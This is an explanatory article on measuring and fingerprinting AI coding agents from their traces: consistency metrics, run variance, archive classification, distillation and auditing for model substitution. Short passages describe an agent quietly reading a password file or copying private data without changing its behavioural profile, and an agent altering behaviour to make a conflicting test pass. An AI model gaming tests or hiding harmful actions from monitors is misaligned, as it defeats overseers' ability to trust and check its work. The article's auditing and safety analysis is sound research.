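| lsdb-1349 | 69.8 | 20.2 | 9.2 | 3.6 |

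These gaps cannot be explained by the agents solving different tasks. But Badertdinov and Golubev selected the tasks as illustrations, so the gaps may be larger than usual. The amount of work in an action also varies. One GPT-5.6 Sol command displayed 800 lines of a file, while one Opus 5 command limited a search to 20 lines of output. On ytmusicapi-909, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 11.6 actions per run but a total of 14.6 reads, tests and inspections of its own changes, presumably because it put several operations on one command line.

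### Reliable differences may be small

When an interval excludes zero, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it may still be small. Suppose the gap between two agents has a standard deviation of 10 actions from task to task. Over 110 tasks, the standard error of the average gap is 10/√110, or about 0.95 actions, so an average gap of two actions would be enough to count as a difference. Few developers would notice a gap of two actions in a run of 40. The 96.7% is the share of pairs that differ on three or more metrics, and it would be the same if every difference were this small.

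The agents in each pair have almost the same pass rate, so none of these habits came with a clear advantage in tasks solved. The habits may still matter to an evaluator who cares about cost, waiting time or how easily a person can review the work. Badertdinov and Golubev leave the relationship with cost and waiting time to future research.

### Effects of effort, harness and model generation

The matched agents share a harness, but they may run at different effort settings, and effort alone can change behaviour substantially. Badertdinov and Golubev ran Opus 4.8 in Claude Code at four effort levels, twice on each of the 110 tasks. The table shows three of the levels:

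| Average per run | Low | Medium | Extra-high |
|---|---|---|---|
| All actions | 31.3 | 35.5 | 54.4 |
| Exploring and reading | 14.4 | 17.8 | 27.1 |
| File changes | 5.4 | 6.1 | 8.3 |
| Formal tests | 4.7 | 4.5 | 5.4 |
| Unproductive tail | 6.1 | 4.3 | 5.6 |
| Runs that inspected the changes after the last write | 12.7% | 24.1% | 66.8% |

Exploring and reading account for 55% of the increase from low to extra-high effort. The agent also became much more likely to inspect its finished changes, for example with `git diff`, but there is no clear evidence that it ran more tests. An evaluator who judged care by the number of tests would therefore see little effect of effort, despite the large increase in inspections. The comparison covers only behaviour, so it does not show whether the extra reading helped the agent solve more tasks.

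The harness influences which tools an agent uses, as with Opus 4.7's much heavier use of a dedicated editing tool in Claude Code. GPT-5.5 almost never used such a tool in the generic harness. In Codex, it made 30.9% of its edits with one but still made 54.6% through Python scripts, so some of its editing habits persisted even when a dedicated tool was available.

*Trajectory shapes*, a blog post by the software company nilenso, describes a case where such a habit caused errors. In 730 runs of GPT-5 in the SWE-agent harness, about 20% of the steps failed. The most notable cause was that GPT-5 kept calling `apply_patch`, the main editing tool in Codex, which SWE-agent did not offer. The post also compares GPT-5 with Sonnet 4.5 in that harness. Sonnet typically started editing 35% of the way through a run, and GPT-5 at 50%. Around 40% of GPT-5's runs contained no verification. Sonnet solved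 43.7% of the tasks and GPT-5 36.3%, so the two agents were not matched on outcomes, and both models are old by late 2026.

Model updates also change behaviour. In the generic harness, Opus 4.6 made 6.9% of its reads with `sed -n`, which prints selected lines of a file, compared with 58.8% for its successor, Opus 4.7, and 57.7% for Opus 5. The share of tests run with pytest's short-output option rose from 22.7% for Opus 4.6 to 99.8% for Opus 5. A description of how "Claude Opus" works may be out of date after one release.

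Badertdinov and Golubev interpret the changes across generations as a move towards more compressed runs. This fits the GPT models, which went from 24.4 actions for GPT-5.4 to 12.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It fits Claude less well, because the average fell from 47.2 actions for Opus 4.6 to 33.2 for Opus 4.8, then rose to 47.6 for Opus 5.

### Profiles of Claude Code and Codex

Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4 are another nearly matched pair, with pass rates one point apart in the study by Shu and colleagues. The table gives their TraceProbe profiles and those of the same models in OpenCode. Each figure is the median over 500 tasks.

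| Metric | Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | Codex, GPT-5.4 | OpenCode, Opus 4.6 | OpenCode, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 27 | 24 | 17 | 14 |
| Tool calls | 25 | 41 | 16.5 | 22 |
| Actions whose changes survived | 27.6% | 36.2% | 23.1% | 16.7% |
| Failed actions | 3.3% | 8.0% | 4.4% | 17.6% |
| Reads and searches outside the files in the developers' fix | 17.6% | 14.3% | 10.2% | 23.0% |

Codex took fewer steps than Claude Code but made many more tool calls, which is possible because one step can contain several calls. A larger share of Codex's actions produced lasting changes, but a larger share also failed. The two agents use different models and different harnesses, so we cannot tell from this comparison whether the model or the harness explains the differences in their behavior.

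The OpenCode columns allow comparisons between harnesses with the same model. GPT-5.4's share of failed actions was more than twice as high in OpenCode as in Codex, while the harness made little difference to Opus 4.6's failures. Shu and colleagues also aligned each model's runs in its two harnesses, task by task. The files the agent searched, read or changed differed noticeably between the two runs on 93.0% of tasks with GPT-5.4 and 18.6% with Opus 4.6. An estimate of a harness's effect from one model may therefore be badly wrong for another.

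TraceProbe's rule for detecting when a test or other validation command passes probably misses many passes, so this part of the profiles looks unreliable. It detected a pass in only 2.6% of the Claude Code runs and 2.4% of the Codex runs. Yet about 38% of the runs across all five agents had a recognised validation command near the end, and most runs produced a correct patch.

These profiles come from a single run per task. To measure how much each metric varies within a task, Shu and colleagues repeated 50 tasks three times with each of the five agents, for 750 additional runs. The sample contains 20 easy, 20 medium and 10 hard tasks, classified by how many of the agents had solved them. The paper reports no variance figures from these runs. With 500 tasks per agent, the large gaps in the table are unlikely to be due to chance, but variance figures would help show whether a small gap, such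 as 24 versus 27 steps, is.

### Consistency of outcome and of path

If an agent is consistent in outcome, it passes or fails the same task every time. If it is consistent in path, it takes similar actions each time. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, give a formula for each. If p is the share of an agent's attempts at a task that succeed, its outcome consistency on that task is

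C = (2p − 1)²

C is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at a task, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The overall score is the average of C over all tasks.

They measure path consistency with two scores. The distributional score compares how often each type of action occurs, and equals 1 minus the average Jensen-Shannon divergence between pairs of runs. The sequential score also accounts for order, and equals 1 minus the average normalized Levenshtein distance between pairs of runs. This distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one sequence into the other, divided by the length of the longer sequence.

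The following runs are invented. Each agent attempts one task twice.

| Agent | First run | Second run | Outcome consistency | Distributional | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Search, read, edit, test: pass | Search, read, edit, test: fail | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | Search, read, edit, test: pass | Test, search, read, edit: pass | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | Search, read, edit, test: fail | Search, read, edit, test: fail | 1 | 1 | 1 |

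Agent A follows the same path both times but writes a wrong condition in its second edit, and the action labels do not record this error. Agent B tests at different points between runs and passes both times. Agent C has perfect consistency scores but never solves the task, so consistency is useful only alongside the pass rate.

Using few runs per task somewhat inflates low outcome scores. Rabanser and colleagues use five runs per task. An agent with a 50% chance of passing each run has a true consistency of 0, but its expected score over five runs is 0.2 because it will sometimes pass four or five times by luck.

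Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on GAIA, a set of research tasks for general assistants, and on τ-bench, which simulates customer service. Outcome consistency was low for all of them, including recent ones. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Neither benchmark involves repairing software, so these results may not carry over to coding agents.

They also found that distributional scores were higher than sequential scores, and concluded that agents reliably choose similar types of action but vary the order. Part of this gap comes from the formulas. For example, the runs "search, search, edit, test" and "search, edit, edit, test" differ in one action, and their distributional score is 0.94 while their sequential score is 0.75. To show that order varies more than choice of action, they would need a baseline, such as the scores of runs with their actions shuffled.

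### How much outcomes vary between identical runs

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports the largest measurement of this variation for coding agents. Its 60,000 runs cover three models in two harnesses at two temperatures, with ten runs of each combination on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its next token (a word or part of a word). At zero, the model should always choose the most probable token.

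Across the 12 configurations, the gap between an agent's best and worst pass rates ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. A gain of two or three points in a single evaluation may therefore be noise. Setting the temperature to zero did not prevent this variation. For example, Qwen3-32B in the R2E-Gym harness still scored between 19.8% and 25.2%. Even then, rounding in parallel calculations and the way a server groups requests can change which token is most probable.

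Results vary much more on individual tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated each agent's pass@5 (the share of tasks solved at least once in five attempts) and pass^5 (the share solved in all five). The difference is the share of tasks with mixed results.

| Agent | Average pass rate | Pass@5 | Pass^5 | Mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% | 37.4% |
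| Devstral-2 in nano-agent | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% | 27.1% |

The first agent would solve more than half the tasks at least once, but fewer than one in six in every run. Bjarnason and colleagues suggest that stronger models are more consistent. The harness also matters in their data, with Devstral-2's average falling from 63.5% in nano-agent to 34.9% in R2E-Gym.

They also calculate how many evaluations a comparison needs. If σ is the standard deviation of the pass rate between runs and Δ is the difference to detect, each agent needs about

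n = 2 × (2.8 × σ / Δ)²

runs of the whole benchmark. The factor 2.8 corresponds to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With the median σ of 1.5 points, a two-point difference takes 9 runs per agent and a one-point difference takes 36.

By the same reasoning, the 60 matched pairs have only approximately equal pass rates. A standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks would be about 3.2 points on 110, if the tasks vary to a similar degree. Averaging over five runs reduces this to 1.4 points, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 2 points. Agents with a measured gap below one point may therefore have true pass rates three or four points apart.

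Outcomes also vary when the score is continuous. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays and scored the result by AUC, the chance that the program ranks a delayed flight above a punctual one. They ran each of six combinations of model and harness 52 times. The typical standard deviation between identical runs was 0.0107, while the averages of the six combinations differed by only 0.0095. With three runs each, the weaker agent came out ahead in 28% to 44% of comparisons. Retraining a finished program changed its score by only about 0.0002, so nearly all the variation came from the code the agents wrote. The study covers one task, and scores on other tasks may vary less.

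### Do varied paths mean an agent is unreliable?

One argument for treating varied paths as a warning is that small early differences may lead to failure. Bjarnason and colleagues found that two runs usually diverge within the first 1% of their tokens. In one example, two runs of Qwen3-32B on a Django task were identical for 93 tokens. One then wrote "Let me search for the Paginator class" and searched a single file, while the other wrote "Let me check the Django source code" and searched a whole folder. The first run inserted the new code in the wrong place and failed, and the second passed.

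The runs in the example diverged before their outcomes differed, but this does not show that the change in wording caused the failure. The first run had found the correct file, so its mistake came later, in the edit. Nearly all pairs of runs diverge early, including pairs with the same outcome, so early divergence alone cannot distinguish reliable agents from unreliable ones.

Less random sampling did not make outcomes more stable for DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent either. Setting the temperature to zero moved the median point of divergence between runs from token 5 to token 56, but the standard deviation of the pass rate stayed at 1.0 percentage point, and the average pass rate dropped from 31.4% to 20.4%.

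The opposing argument is that a task may have several sound solutions. Rabanser and colleagues accept this and note that an agent that explores different paths may cope better with obstacles. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol worked very differently on the three tasks that both solved every time, which shows that different agents can succeed by different routes. This supports the argument, but it doesn't show that one agent can switch between routes without risk.

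Variation can even be useful if someone can check the results and keep the best one. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka took three attempts, discarded any that broke the task's data rules and kept the one with the best score on the data available to the agent. On hidden data, the median AUC of the selected programs was 0.0081 higher than that of single attempts. A developer with few tests may lack a good way to choose between attempts.

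None of these studies directly tests whether varied paths predict varied outcomes in coding. A researcher could run one agent repeatedly on one task and check whether paths differ more between runs with different outcomes than between runs with the same outcome. Comparing runs only within a task would control for difficulty, since hard tasks can cause both varied paths and failures. Until someone does this, mixed results on the same task are much better evidence of unreliability than varied paths.

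A company may still need path consistency, for example to audit each step or predict costs. Rabanser and colleagues describe an agent that uses 1,000 tokens and three tool calls on one run, then 50,000 tokens and 47 calls on an identical request. Both runs may produce the right answer, but the second would exceed a budget based on the first.

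## Archive studies: identifying an agent from its recorded runs

Agents with the same pass rate can work so differently that a researcher might be able to recognise one from its traces alone. Benchmark projects publish traces from the agents on their leaderboards, so researchers have thousands of labelled runs to test this on. But they cannot choose which tasks each agent attempted or which harness it used, and they depend on the submitters to label the runs correctly.

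### Testing for a fingerprint

A behavioural fingerprint has to be stable across an agent's runs, including runs on new tasks, and different from the patterns of other agents. Always testing after the last edit is a stable habit, but it can't identify an agent if every other agent does the same.

Researchers can test both requirements at once with a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples. They convert each run into numbers, such as the frequency of each pair of consecutive actions, and train the classifier on runs whose agents they know. Then they test whether it can identify the agents behind new runs. It can beat random guessing only if the runs contain patterns that differ between agents and carry over from the old runs to the new ones.

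An agent's recorded runs may be identifiable by the model's way of working, but also by a tool that only one harness offers, a quirk of the log format, or a difference in the tasks that the agents attempted.

### Single runs from the SWE-bench archive

Oderinwale collected public SWE-bench traces from ten agents. Seven use the SWE-agent harness, and the other three use Agentless, Moatless and DARS. The newest well-known model among them is Claude 4, from 2025, so the results may not hold for current agents.

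Her classifier named the correct agent for 85.7% of unseen runs, compared with 11.1% by chance. The latest revision of the paper gives this figure in the abstract and main text but "near 90%" in the conclusion, without explaining the difference.

The chance rate of 11.1%, or one in nine, is also puzzling because the paper lists ten agents. A table of results by agent covers 2,639 runs from nine agents and omits SWE-agent-LM-32B, a model trained on runs of Claude 3.7. Yet Oderinwale names that model as one of the two easiest to identify, so she must have included it in at least one comparison.

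To check whether the classifier had merely learned which actions go with which bug, she divided the runs into five groups by task, trained on four groups and tested on the fifth. Accuracy changed by only 0.7 percentage points, so the classifier did not depend on having seen the same tasks. It had probably seen the same projects, though, since SWE-bench draws its tasks from only 12.

Oderinwale also lists the action pair that best distinguishes each agent. In the table below, the factor measures how strongly the agent overuses the pair, and the share is the pair's proportion of all consecutive action pairs.

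| Agent | Characteristic pair | Factor | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARS, DeepSeek-R1 | Search, create file | 31.6 | 2.2% |
| Moatless, DeepSeek-V3 | Edit, submit | 15.7 | 6.4% |
| Agentless, Claude 3.5 | Test, test | 12.5 | 11.1% |
| SWE-agent, Claude 3.7 (thinking) | Create file, test | 9.7 | 2.9% |
| SWE-agent, SWE-agent-LM-32B | Create file, test | 6.0 | 2.3% |
| SWE-agent, Claude 4 | Read, read | 5.0 | 60.3% |
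| SWE-agent, Claude 3 Opus | Create file, edit | 4.7 | 11.7% |
| SWE-agent, GPT-4 | Create file, edit | 3.3 | 9.2% |
| SWE-agent, GPT-4o | Test, edit | 3.3 | 14.1% |
| SWE-agent, Claude 3.5 | Test, edit | 2.5 | 11.5% |

A pair with a high factor can still be missing from many runs. DARS runs average 24 steps, so a pair with a 2.2% share occurs about once every two runs. Moatless runs average 13 steps, and about three in four would contain an edit followed directly by submission. Claude 4 has a much lower factor, but its pair occurs about 38 times in an average run.

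GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus have the same characteristic pair, and they were also the hardest agents to tell apart, with F1 scores between 0.20 and 0.30. These scores probably come from a different test than the overall accuracy of 85.7%. Each of the two agents has 300 runs, so an F1 of 0.30 on both would limit accuracy over all nine agents to about 84%, even if the classifier identified the other seven perfectly.

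### Harnesses, tools and labels in the archive

Agentless, Moatless and DARS each appear with only one model, so a classifier that recognised the harness would identify those three agents without learning anything about their models. If it then guessed at random among the six SWE-agent agents in the nine-agent table, it would still be right on about 45% of all runs, which is a more demanding baseline than the 11.1% chance rate.

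The classifier's overall accuracy was 85.7%, much higher than 45%. If it identified every run from the three other harnesses correctly, it must have been right on about 78% of the SWE-agent runs. Random guessing among the six agents in those runs would give 17%, so something besides the name of the harness must have separated them.

The model is the obvious explanation, but SWE-agent also changed over this period. Its developers introduced it in March 2024 and released version 1.0 in March 2025, according to the SWE-bench news list. Oderinwale lists the harness as "SWE-agent" without a version number, so the older and newer models may have used different versions with different tools.

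Another of her results is consistent with this. About 90% of Claude 3.5's runs contained a test within five steps of an edit, compared with 18% for Claude 3.7 and 0% for Claude 4. Claude 4 solved 59.0% of its tasks, the most of any agent, so it probably tested at least some edits promptly. Oderinwale reports that the newer Claude models spent the largest share of their time in the shell, and the labelling rules may have missed tests they ran there. A classifier could recognise Claude 4 from such an error as easily as from a real habit.

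The DARS entry shows how a label in an archive can mislead. Oderinwale lists its model as DeepSeek-R1, with a pass rate of 47.0%. *DARS* (Aggarwal, Kamal and colleagues, 2025) reports the same rate for a system in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet took the actions and DeepSeek-R1 only reviewed the finished patches. If these are the same runs, the label names the reviewer rather than the model that acted. The harness also explains part of the fingerprint, because Aggarwal and colleagues built DARS from SWE-agent and added the repository search command that appears in the entry's characteristic pair.

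Labels are unreliable across the wider archive too. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) reports that only 61 of 134 submissions on SWE-bench Verified have a single usable model tag. Some submitters wrote `claude-sonnet-4` and others `claude-4-sonnet` for the same model, and some entered a web address. If researchers treat two spellings as two agents, the classifier has to distinguish between runs of the same agent. A correct prediction also does not identify which model acted if the tag covers several.

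### Matching 111 stacks across repositories

Badertdinov and Golubev ran a much larger test on traces from the SWE-rebench leaderboard, which draws its tasks from recent GitHub activity. They compared 111 agent stacks on Python tasks from 413 repositories, using about 134,000 runs. They averaged many runs into one profile per stack, rather than classifying single runs, and checked whether they could match profiles from different repositories.

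Each profile contains eight features. The table gives their values for an invented run in which the agent searches, reads two files, edits one, runs a test that passes and inspects its changes with `git diff`.

| Feature | Value | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration share, including reads | 0.50 | 3 of 6 actions |
| File-read share | 0.33 | 2 of 6 actions |
| Non-test write rate | 0.17 | 1 of 6 actions |
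| Formal-test rate | 0.17 | 1 test per 6 actions |
| Normalised entropy | 0.97 | 2.25 bits out of a possible 2.32 |
| Tool-switch rate | 0.80 | 4 of 5 consecutive pairs change type |
| Inspection after the last write | 1 | The agent ran `git diff` |
| Unverified termination | 0 | A test passed after the edit |

The run's maximum possible entropy is 2.32 bits, which it would reach if its five types of action were equally common. The last two features are yes-or-no values for one run and become proportions when averaged over many. The profile leaves out task outcomes, token counts, the total number of actions and the names of the harness's tools.

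The test proceeds in four steps:

1. Split the repositories into two groups of 207 and 206, with none in common.
2. Calculate a profile for each stack in each group.
3. Take one stack's profile from the first group and find the most similar profile in the second.
4. Count the match as correct if both profiles belong to the same stack, then repeat in the other direction.

For two profiles a and b, the similarity measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

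cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The similarity score equals 1 when two profiles have their features in the same proportions. Across the 222 queries from both directions, the nearest profile was correct 85.1% of the time, compared with 0.9% for random guessing. The correct stack was among the three nearest in 96.8% of queries.

Badertdinov and Golubev repeated the test with parts of the profile and with a restricted set of stacks:

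| Test | Nearest is correct | Correct in nearest three | Average similarity, same stack | Average similarity, nearest other stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight features | 85.1% | 96.8% | 0.972 | 0.914 |
| First four features (actions) | 62.6% | 86.5% | 0.971 | 0.966 |
| Last four features (sequence and verification) | 56.8% | 79.7% | 0.960 | 0.968 |
| All eight features, 107 stacks in one harness | 85.5% | 97.7% | 0.973 | 0.914 |

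The four action features alone leave many stacks almost indistinguishable, with an average gap of only 0.005 between a stack's own profile and the nearest other profile. The last four features do slightly worse by themselves. Using all eight widens the gap to 0.058, so the two sets must contain partly different information. Two agents may have the same mix of actions but behave differently at the end of a run.

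Parser errors could also make a model easier to recognise with this method. If the parser mislabels one model's actions more often than others', the same errors will recur in both groups of repositories. Badertdinov and Golubev tested part of this problem by excluding runs with commands the parser could not classify, and matching accuracy stayed between 83.8% and 89.0%. The filter does not catch commands the parser classified wrongly, so high matching accuracy is not evidence that the labels are correct.

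### Different tasks for different stacks

Splitting the repositories does not ensure that all stacks attempted similar tasks. Badertdinov and Golubev warn that differences in the mix of tasks may contribute to the 85.1%, and that the result therefore doesn't establish a signature independent of the tasks.

The method could match a stack's two profiles correctly because of the tasks it attempted, even if every stack would work identically on the same task. Suppose one stack attempted mostly long repairs from 2026, while another attempted mostly short ones from 2025. Long repairs may require more searching, so the first stack could have a high exploration share in both groups of repositories. The Python tasks span January 2025 to May 2026, which makes such differences possible.

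Their test across programming languages avoids this problem. It covers 16 stacks and 111 tasks in Go, Java, Python, Rust and TypeScript, with five runs per stack on each task, or 8,880 runs in total. For each task, they subtracted the average of all 16 stacks from each stack's features. If a task makes every agent read a lot, the subtraction removes that shared effect and leaves how much more or less each agent read than the average.

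They then built profiles from three languages and matched them with profiles from the other two, using all ten possible splits and matching in both directions. The nearest profile was correct in 90.3% of the 320 queries, compared with 6.25% by chance. This is better evidence for a lasting fingerprint than the larger test, because every stack attempted the same tasks.

The 90.3% is not directly comparable with the 85.1% because there were only 16 candidates and the profile used a different set of 12 features: the shares of ten types of action, plus entropy and switch rate. The action shares alone reached 87.5%, while entropy and switch rate alone reached 36.3%. Most of the information therefore came from how often each stack took each type of action.

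The share of correct matches also varied widely between splits, falling to 56.3% in the worst one. The 320 queries reuse the same 16 stacks and five languages, so they provide less evidence than 320 independent tests would. Because the features are relative to the group average, an investigator could not calculate this profile for an unknown agent without runs from other agents on the same tasks.

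### Model, harness or whole stack

In both tests by Badertdinov and Golubev, each answer is a whole stack, so a correct match does not show which part of it produced the pattern.

In the repository test, 107 of the 111 stacks used the same generic harness, and accuracy among them was 85.5%, so harness differences explain almost none of the result. In the language test, accuracy among the 13 stacks that shared a harness was 88.5%, with 7.7% expected by chance. The model and its settings evidently leave a recognisable pattern when the harness is fixed, although the caution about task composition still applies to the 107 stacks.

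To show that a model keeps the same pattern wherever it runs, researchers would have to learn its fingerprint in one harness and recognise it in another, which neither study did. The earlier comparisons suggest this would be difficult, since changing the harness can almost completely alter how a model reads and edits, and changing the effort level can greatly increase how much it explores.

Oderinwale provides a rough comparison of these influences using Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two agents distribute their actions identically:

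| Comparison | Divergence |
|---|---|
| Teacher and distilled student | 0.250 |
| Models of one family, different generations | 0.518 |
| One model in two harnesses | 0.533 |

On these figures, moving a model to another harness changed its behaviour about as much as replacing it with a model from a different generation. But only Claude 3.5 is listed with two harnesses, SWE-agent and Agentless, and Agentless is an extreme case because it follows a fixed sequence of steps. A model's behaviour might differ much less between two harnesses that both let it choose its next action.

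The divergence of 0.533 is also hard to reconcile with the result that Agentless's whole sequence merged into a single unit. An agent that uses only one unit has a divergence of 1 from any agent that never uses it. A divergence of 0.533 would require about a quarter of Claude 3.5's units in SWE-agent to be that same 13-step sequence, which is very unlikely. The divergences were probably computed with a different vocabulary than the entropy figures.

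### Teachers and distilled students

In distillation, developers train a student model on the outputs of a teacher. SWE-agent-LM-32B was trained on runs of Claude 3.7, and Oderinwale found that these two had the lowest divergence of any pair of agents. They also share a characteristic pair of actions, creating a file and then running a test. She concludes that a student takes its procedural style largely from its teacher.

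A single pair can't establish that. The student started as Qwen2.5-32B, but the comparison doesn't include that model before training or a student of any other teacher. Training on SWE-agent runs might teach any model the harness's usual workflow, which would bring it closer to many models that use SWE-agent, not just Claude 3.7.

The two models probably attempted mostly different tasks as well. The teacher has 284 runs, which fits SWE-bench Lite (300 tasks), and the student has 499, which fits SWE-bench Verified (500 tasks). According to *Coding Agents Have Converged*, the two sets share only 93 tasks. Different tasks would normally make agents look less alike, so they are unlikely to explain the low divergence, but they make that divergence harder to compare with the other values.

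Oderinwale also suggests that imitating the teacher may help the student succeed. The student's passing runs shared 20.4% of the teacher's tool signatures, and its failing runs shared 19.3%. This gap of about one percentage point is very weak support, especially because passing and failing runs involve tasks of different difficulty.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a stronger design, a controlled experiment, though outside coding. In *When Agents Look the Same*, they trained Qwen2.5-14B on 200 customer-service runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5. They measured its similarity to Claude before and after training, and also to DeepSeek R1, which was not used in training. Their similarity measure combines which optional tools an agent chooses, its habits between consecutive calls, and how it reuses earlier results.

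| Similarity of the student to | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (teacher) | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek R1 (control) | 0.64 | 0.59 |

The student became more like its teacher and less like the control. A more general measure, based on how many changes turn one graph of actions into another, rose by 0.23 for the teacher and by 0.20 for the control. A researcher using that measure without a control might have mistaken general improvement for imitation. The experiment involves only one student and one teacher, and Yang and colleagues note that nobody has validated the measure on publicly deployed models with a confirmed teacher.

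In the same study, Kimi-K2 (thinking), from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 82.7% for similarity to Claude Sonnet 4.5, almost the same as Anthropic's own Opus 4.1 at 83.0%. Yang and colleagues interpret this as a sign of inherited behaviour. Similar training data or goals could also produce it, so similarity alone justifies investigating distillation but doesn't prove it.

### One run or hundreds

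Oderinwale's 85.7% and Badertdinov and Golubev's 85.1% measure different abilities. Her classifier attributes one run at a time, while the repository test uses profiles that each average about 600 runs the researchers already knew came from the same stack.

Averaging over many runs makes small differences between agents much easier to detect. Suppose agent A inspects its changes in 60% of runs and agent B in 40%. An investigator who has one run, and guesses A if it contains an inspection and B otherwise, will be right 60% of the time. With 100 runs from one of the two agents, the investigator can guess A if more than half contain an inspection and will be right about 98% of the time, even though the agents' habits are the same.

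An aggregate profile suits a company that wants to know whether the agent behind a month of its own logs has changed. It is much less suitable for an investigator with only one suspicious session. It can also fail if the logs mix several agents, because the average may resemble none of them. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) takes an intermediate approach, combining six runs into each sample.

Both studies use closed-set identification, in which every run comes from a known agent. Either method would therefore match a run from an unknown agent to one of the known ones. To reject such a run, the method would need a minimum similarity for a match. The averages of 0.972 for the same stack and 0.914 for the nearest other stack are not enough to tell whether such a threshold would work, because individual values may overlap.

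### Identity and safety

Knowing which agent produced a run does not show that the run was safe. In the profile of Badertdinov and Golubev, opening a source file and opening a file of passwords both count as file reads. An agent could therefore open the password file instead of the source file without changing any of the eight features. Averaging across runs makes harm even harder to detect, since a single harmful run among 600 changes a yes-or-no feature by less than 0.2 percentage points.

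An agent's fingerprint may also stay much the same when its instructions change. If an attacker tells the agent to copy private data, it may search, read and run commands much as it usually does. A changed fingerprint does not prove harm either, because an ordinary model update or a higher effort setting can also change it.

Identification is useful for safety when someone has already evaluated the agent and needs to know whether the same stack is still running. Even then, the earlier evaluation may not apply to new conditions. Badertdinov and Golubev note that all their runs come from one benchmark, that models may recognise when they are being evaluated, and that the profiles may not carry over unchanged to deployed agents.

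## Controlled tests: checking which model is behind a coding agent

Unlike researchers working from archives, a customer checking which model a service uses can choose the tasks, keep the harness fixed, and compare the new runs with runs of a model whose identity is known.

### Model substitution

Many developers run the harness on their own computers while a remote service supplies the model. They can see every search, edit and test, but they rely on the service to tell them which model is choosing those actions. In model substitution, the service advertises one model and answers with another. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes several motives. A provider may save money by using a smaller model or a quantised copy, which stores the model's weights at lower numerical precision. The provider may also send requests to a less busy model when demand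 is high.

There is some evidence that resellers substitute one model for another. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 endpoints at three popular unofficial resellers of models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, and 11 failed a fingerprint check. On a set of medical questions, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through Google's own service but about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues caution that a fingerprint match with another model supports substitution but does not prove it. The three resellers may also be better or worse than the rest of the market.

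Providers disclose some rerouting. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* page, the company sends requests for GPT-5.3-Codex to the older GPT-5.2 if automated monitors flag them as risky cyber activity. At first, only an early test version of the Codex command-line program notified users of the rerouting, and OpenAI promised to add notices to its other products within days.

Asking a model for its name is an unreliable way to identify it. In *CAPTA*, Yan, Huang and Duan (2026) asked 25 models for their names ten times each, and only 20 of the 250 answers (8%) named the exact model. All ten answers from DeepSeek-V4-Flash named GPT-4o-mini.

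### Why tests built for chat transfer poorly

Model Equality Testing (MET) is a typical test for chat services. The auditor sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then checks whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same distribution. MET measures similarity by counting how often two answers have the same token in the same position.

This comparison is harder with an agent because the harness's instructions and the tool results also influence each answer. Some services return only the tool call, without the text around it. A provider may also add its own system prompt, which changes the wording of the answers even if the model is right.

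*AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often tests wrongly report that a model has been substituted when only a system prompt has been added. MET did so in 67% of cases, another text-based test in 53%, and the paper's own test in 7%. The paper's test offers the model several tools that do the same job, such as three ways to create a calendar entry, and compares how often the model picks each one. These rates come from only five models. In a separate comparison of 630 pairs of different models, all three tests detected every difference, so the advantage of using tool choices was fewer false reports.

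Questions can still identify the model inside an agent if the possible answers are limited. Yan and colleagues used multiple-choice questions about arbitrary preferences, such as "Choose one African animal," in place of the puzzles that websites use to block bots. Across seven models in four agents, 30 answers identified the correct model 99.7% of the time. With only 10 answers, accuracy for Claude Sonnet 5 in the OpenClaw agent fell to 67.1%. They think a security notice that OpenClaw adds to outside content may have changed the model's choices.

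### LIDAR's three pairs of tasks

*Who Is Behind the Harness?* presents LIDAR, a test that identifies a model from how it carries out small programming tasks. The auditor sets these tasks, whereas ProcGrep takes its passive fingerprints from existing runs. The auditor also controls the harness, the project files and the log, while the service controls the model and may add instructions or alter the model's messages in transit.

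There are three tasks, each with two versions:

| Pair | Task | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERIFY | Fix `is_blank`, which mishandles text made up only of spaces | The prompt does not mention testing | The prompt requires a test run and a report of the result |
| RECOVER | Run the tests, fix `is_even`, then confirm that the tests pass | The first test run works normally | The first test run fails with a temporary error that is safe to retry |
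| RESOLVE | Make `normalize_username` trim spaces, convert to lower case and reject empty names, without changing the tests | The tests agree with these instructions | One test requires the function to preserve capital letters |

In VERIFY, version A shows whether the agent checks its work without being told to. In one set of OpenCode runs, DeepSeek V4-Pro read the file, edited it and replied. Kimi K2.7 read the file again after its edit, and MiniMax M3 ran the unit tests.

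In RECOVER, the agent may retry immediately, investigate the error, or change code that didn't cause it. In RESOLVE, the agent's instructions are to explain any conflict and follow the specification, so an agent that preserves capitals to make the test pass has disobeyed them. A hidden check determines whether the final code follows the specification.

LIDAR keeps the results of both versions because the difference between them loses information. The difference is zero whether an agent runs a test in both versions of VERIFY or in neither.

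### From six runs to a match

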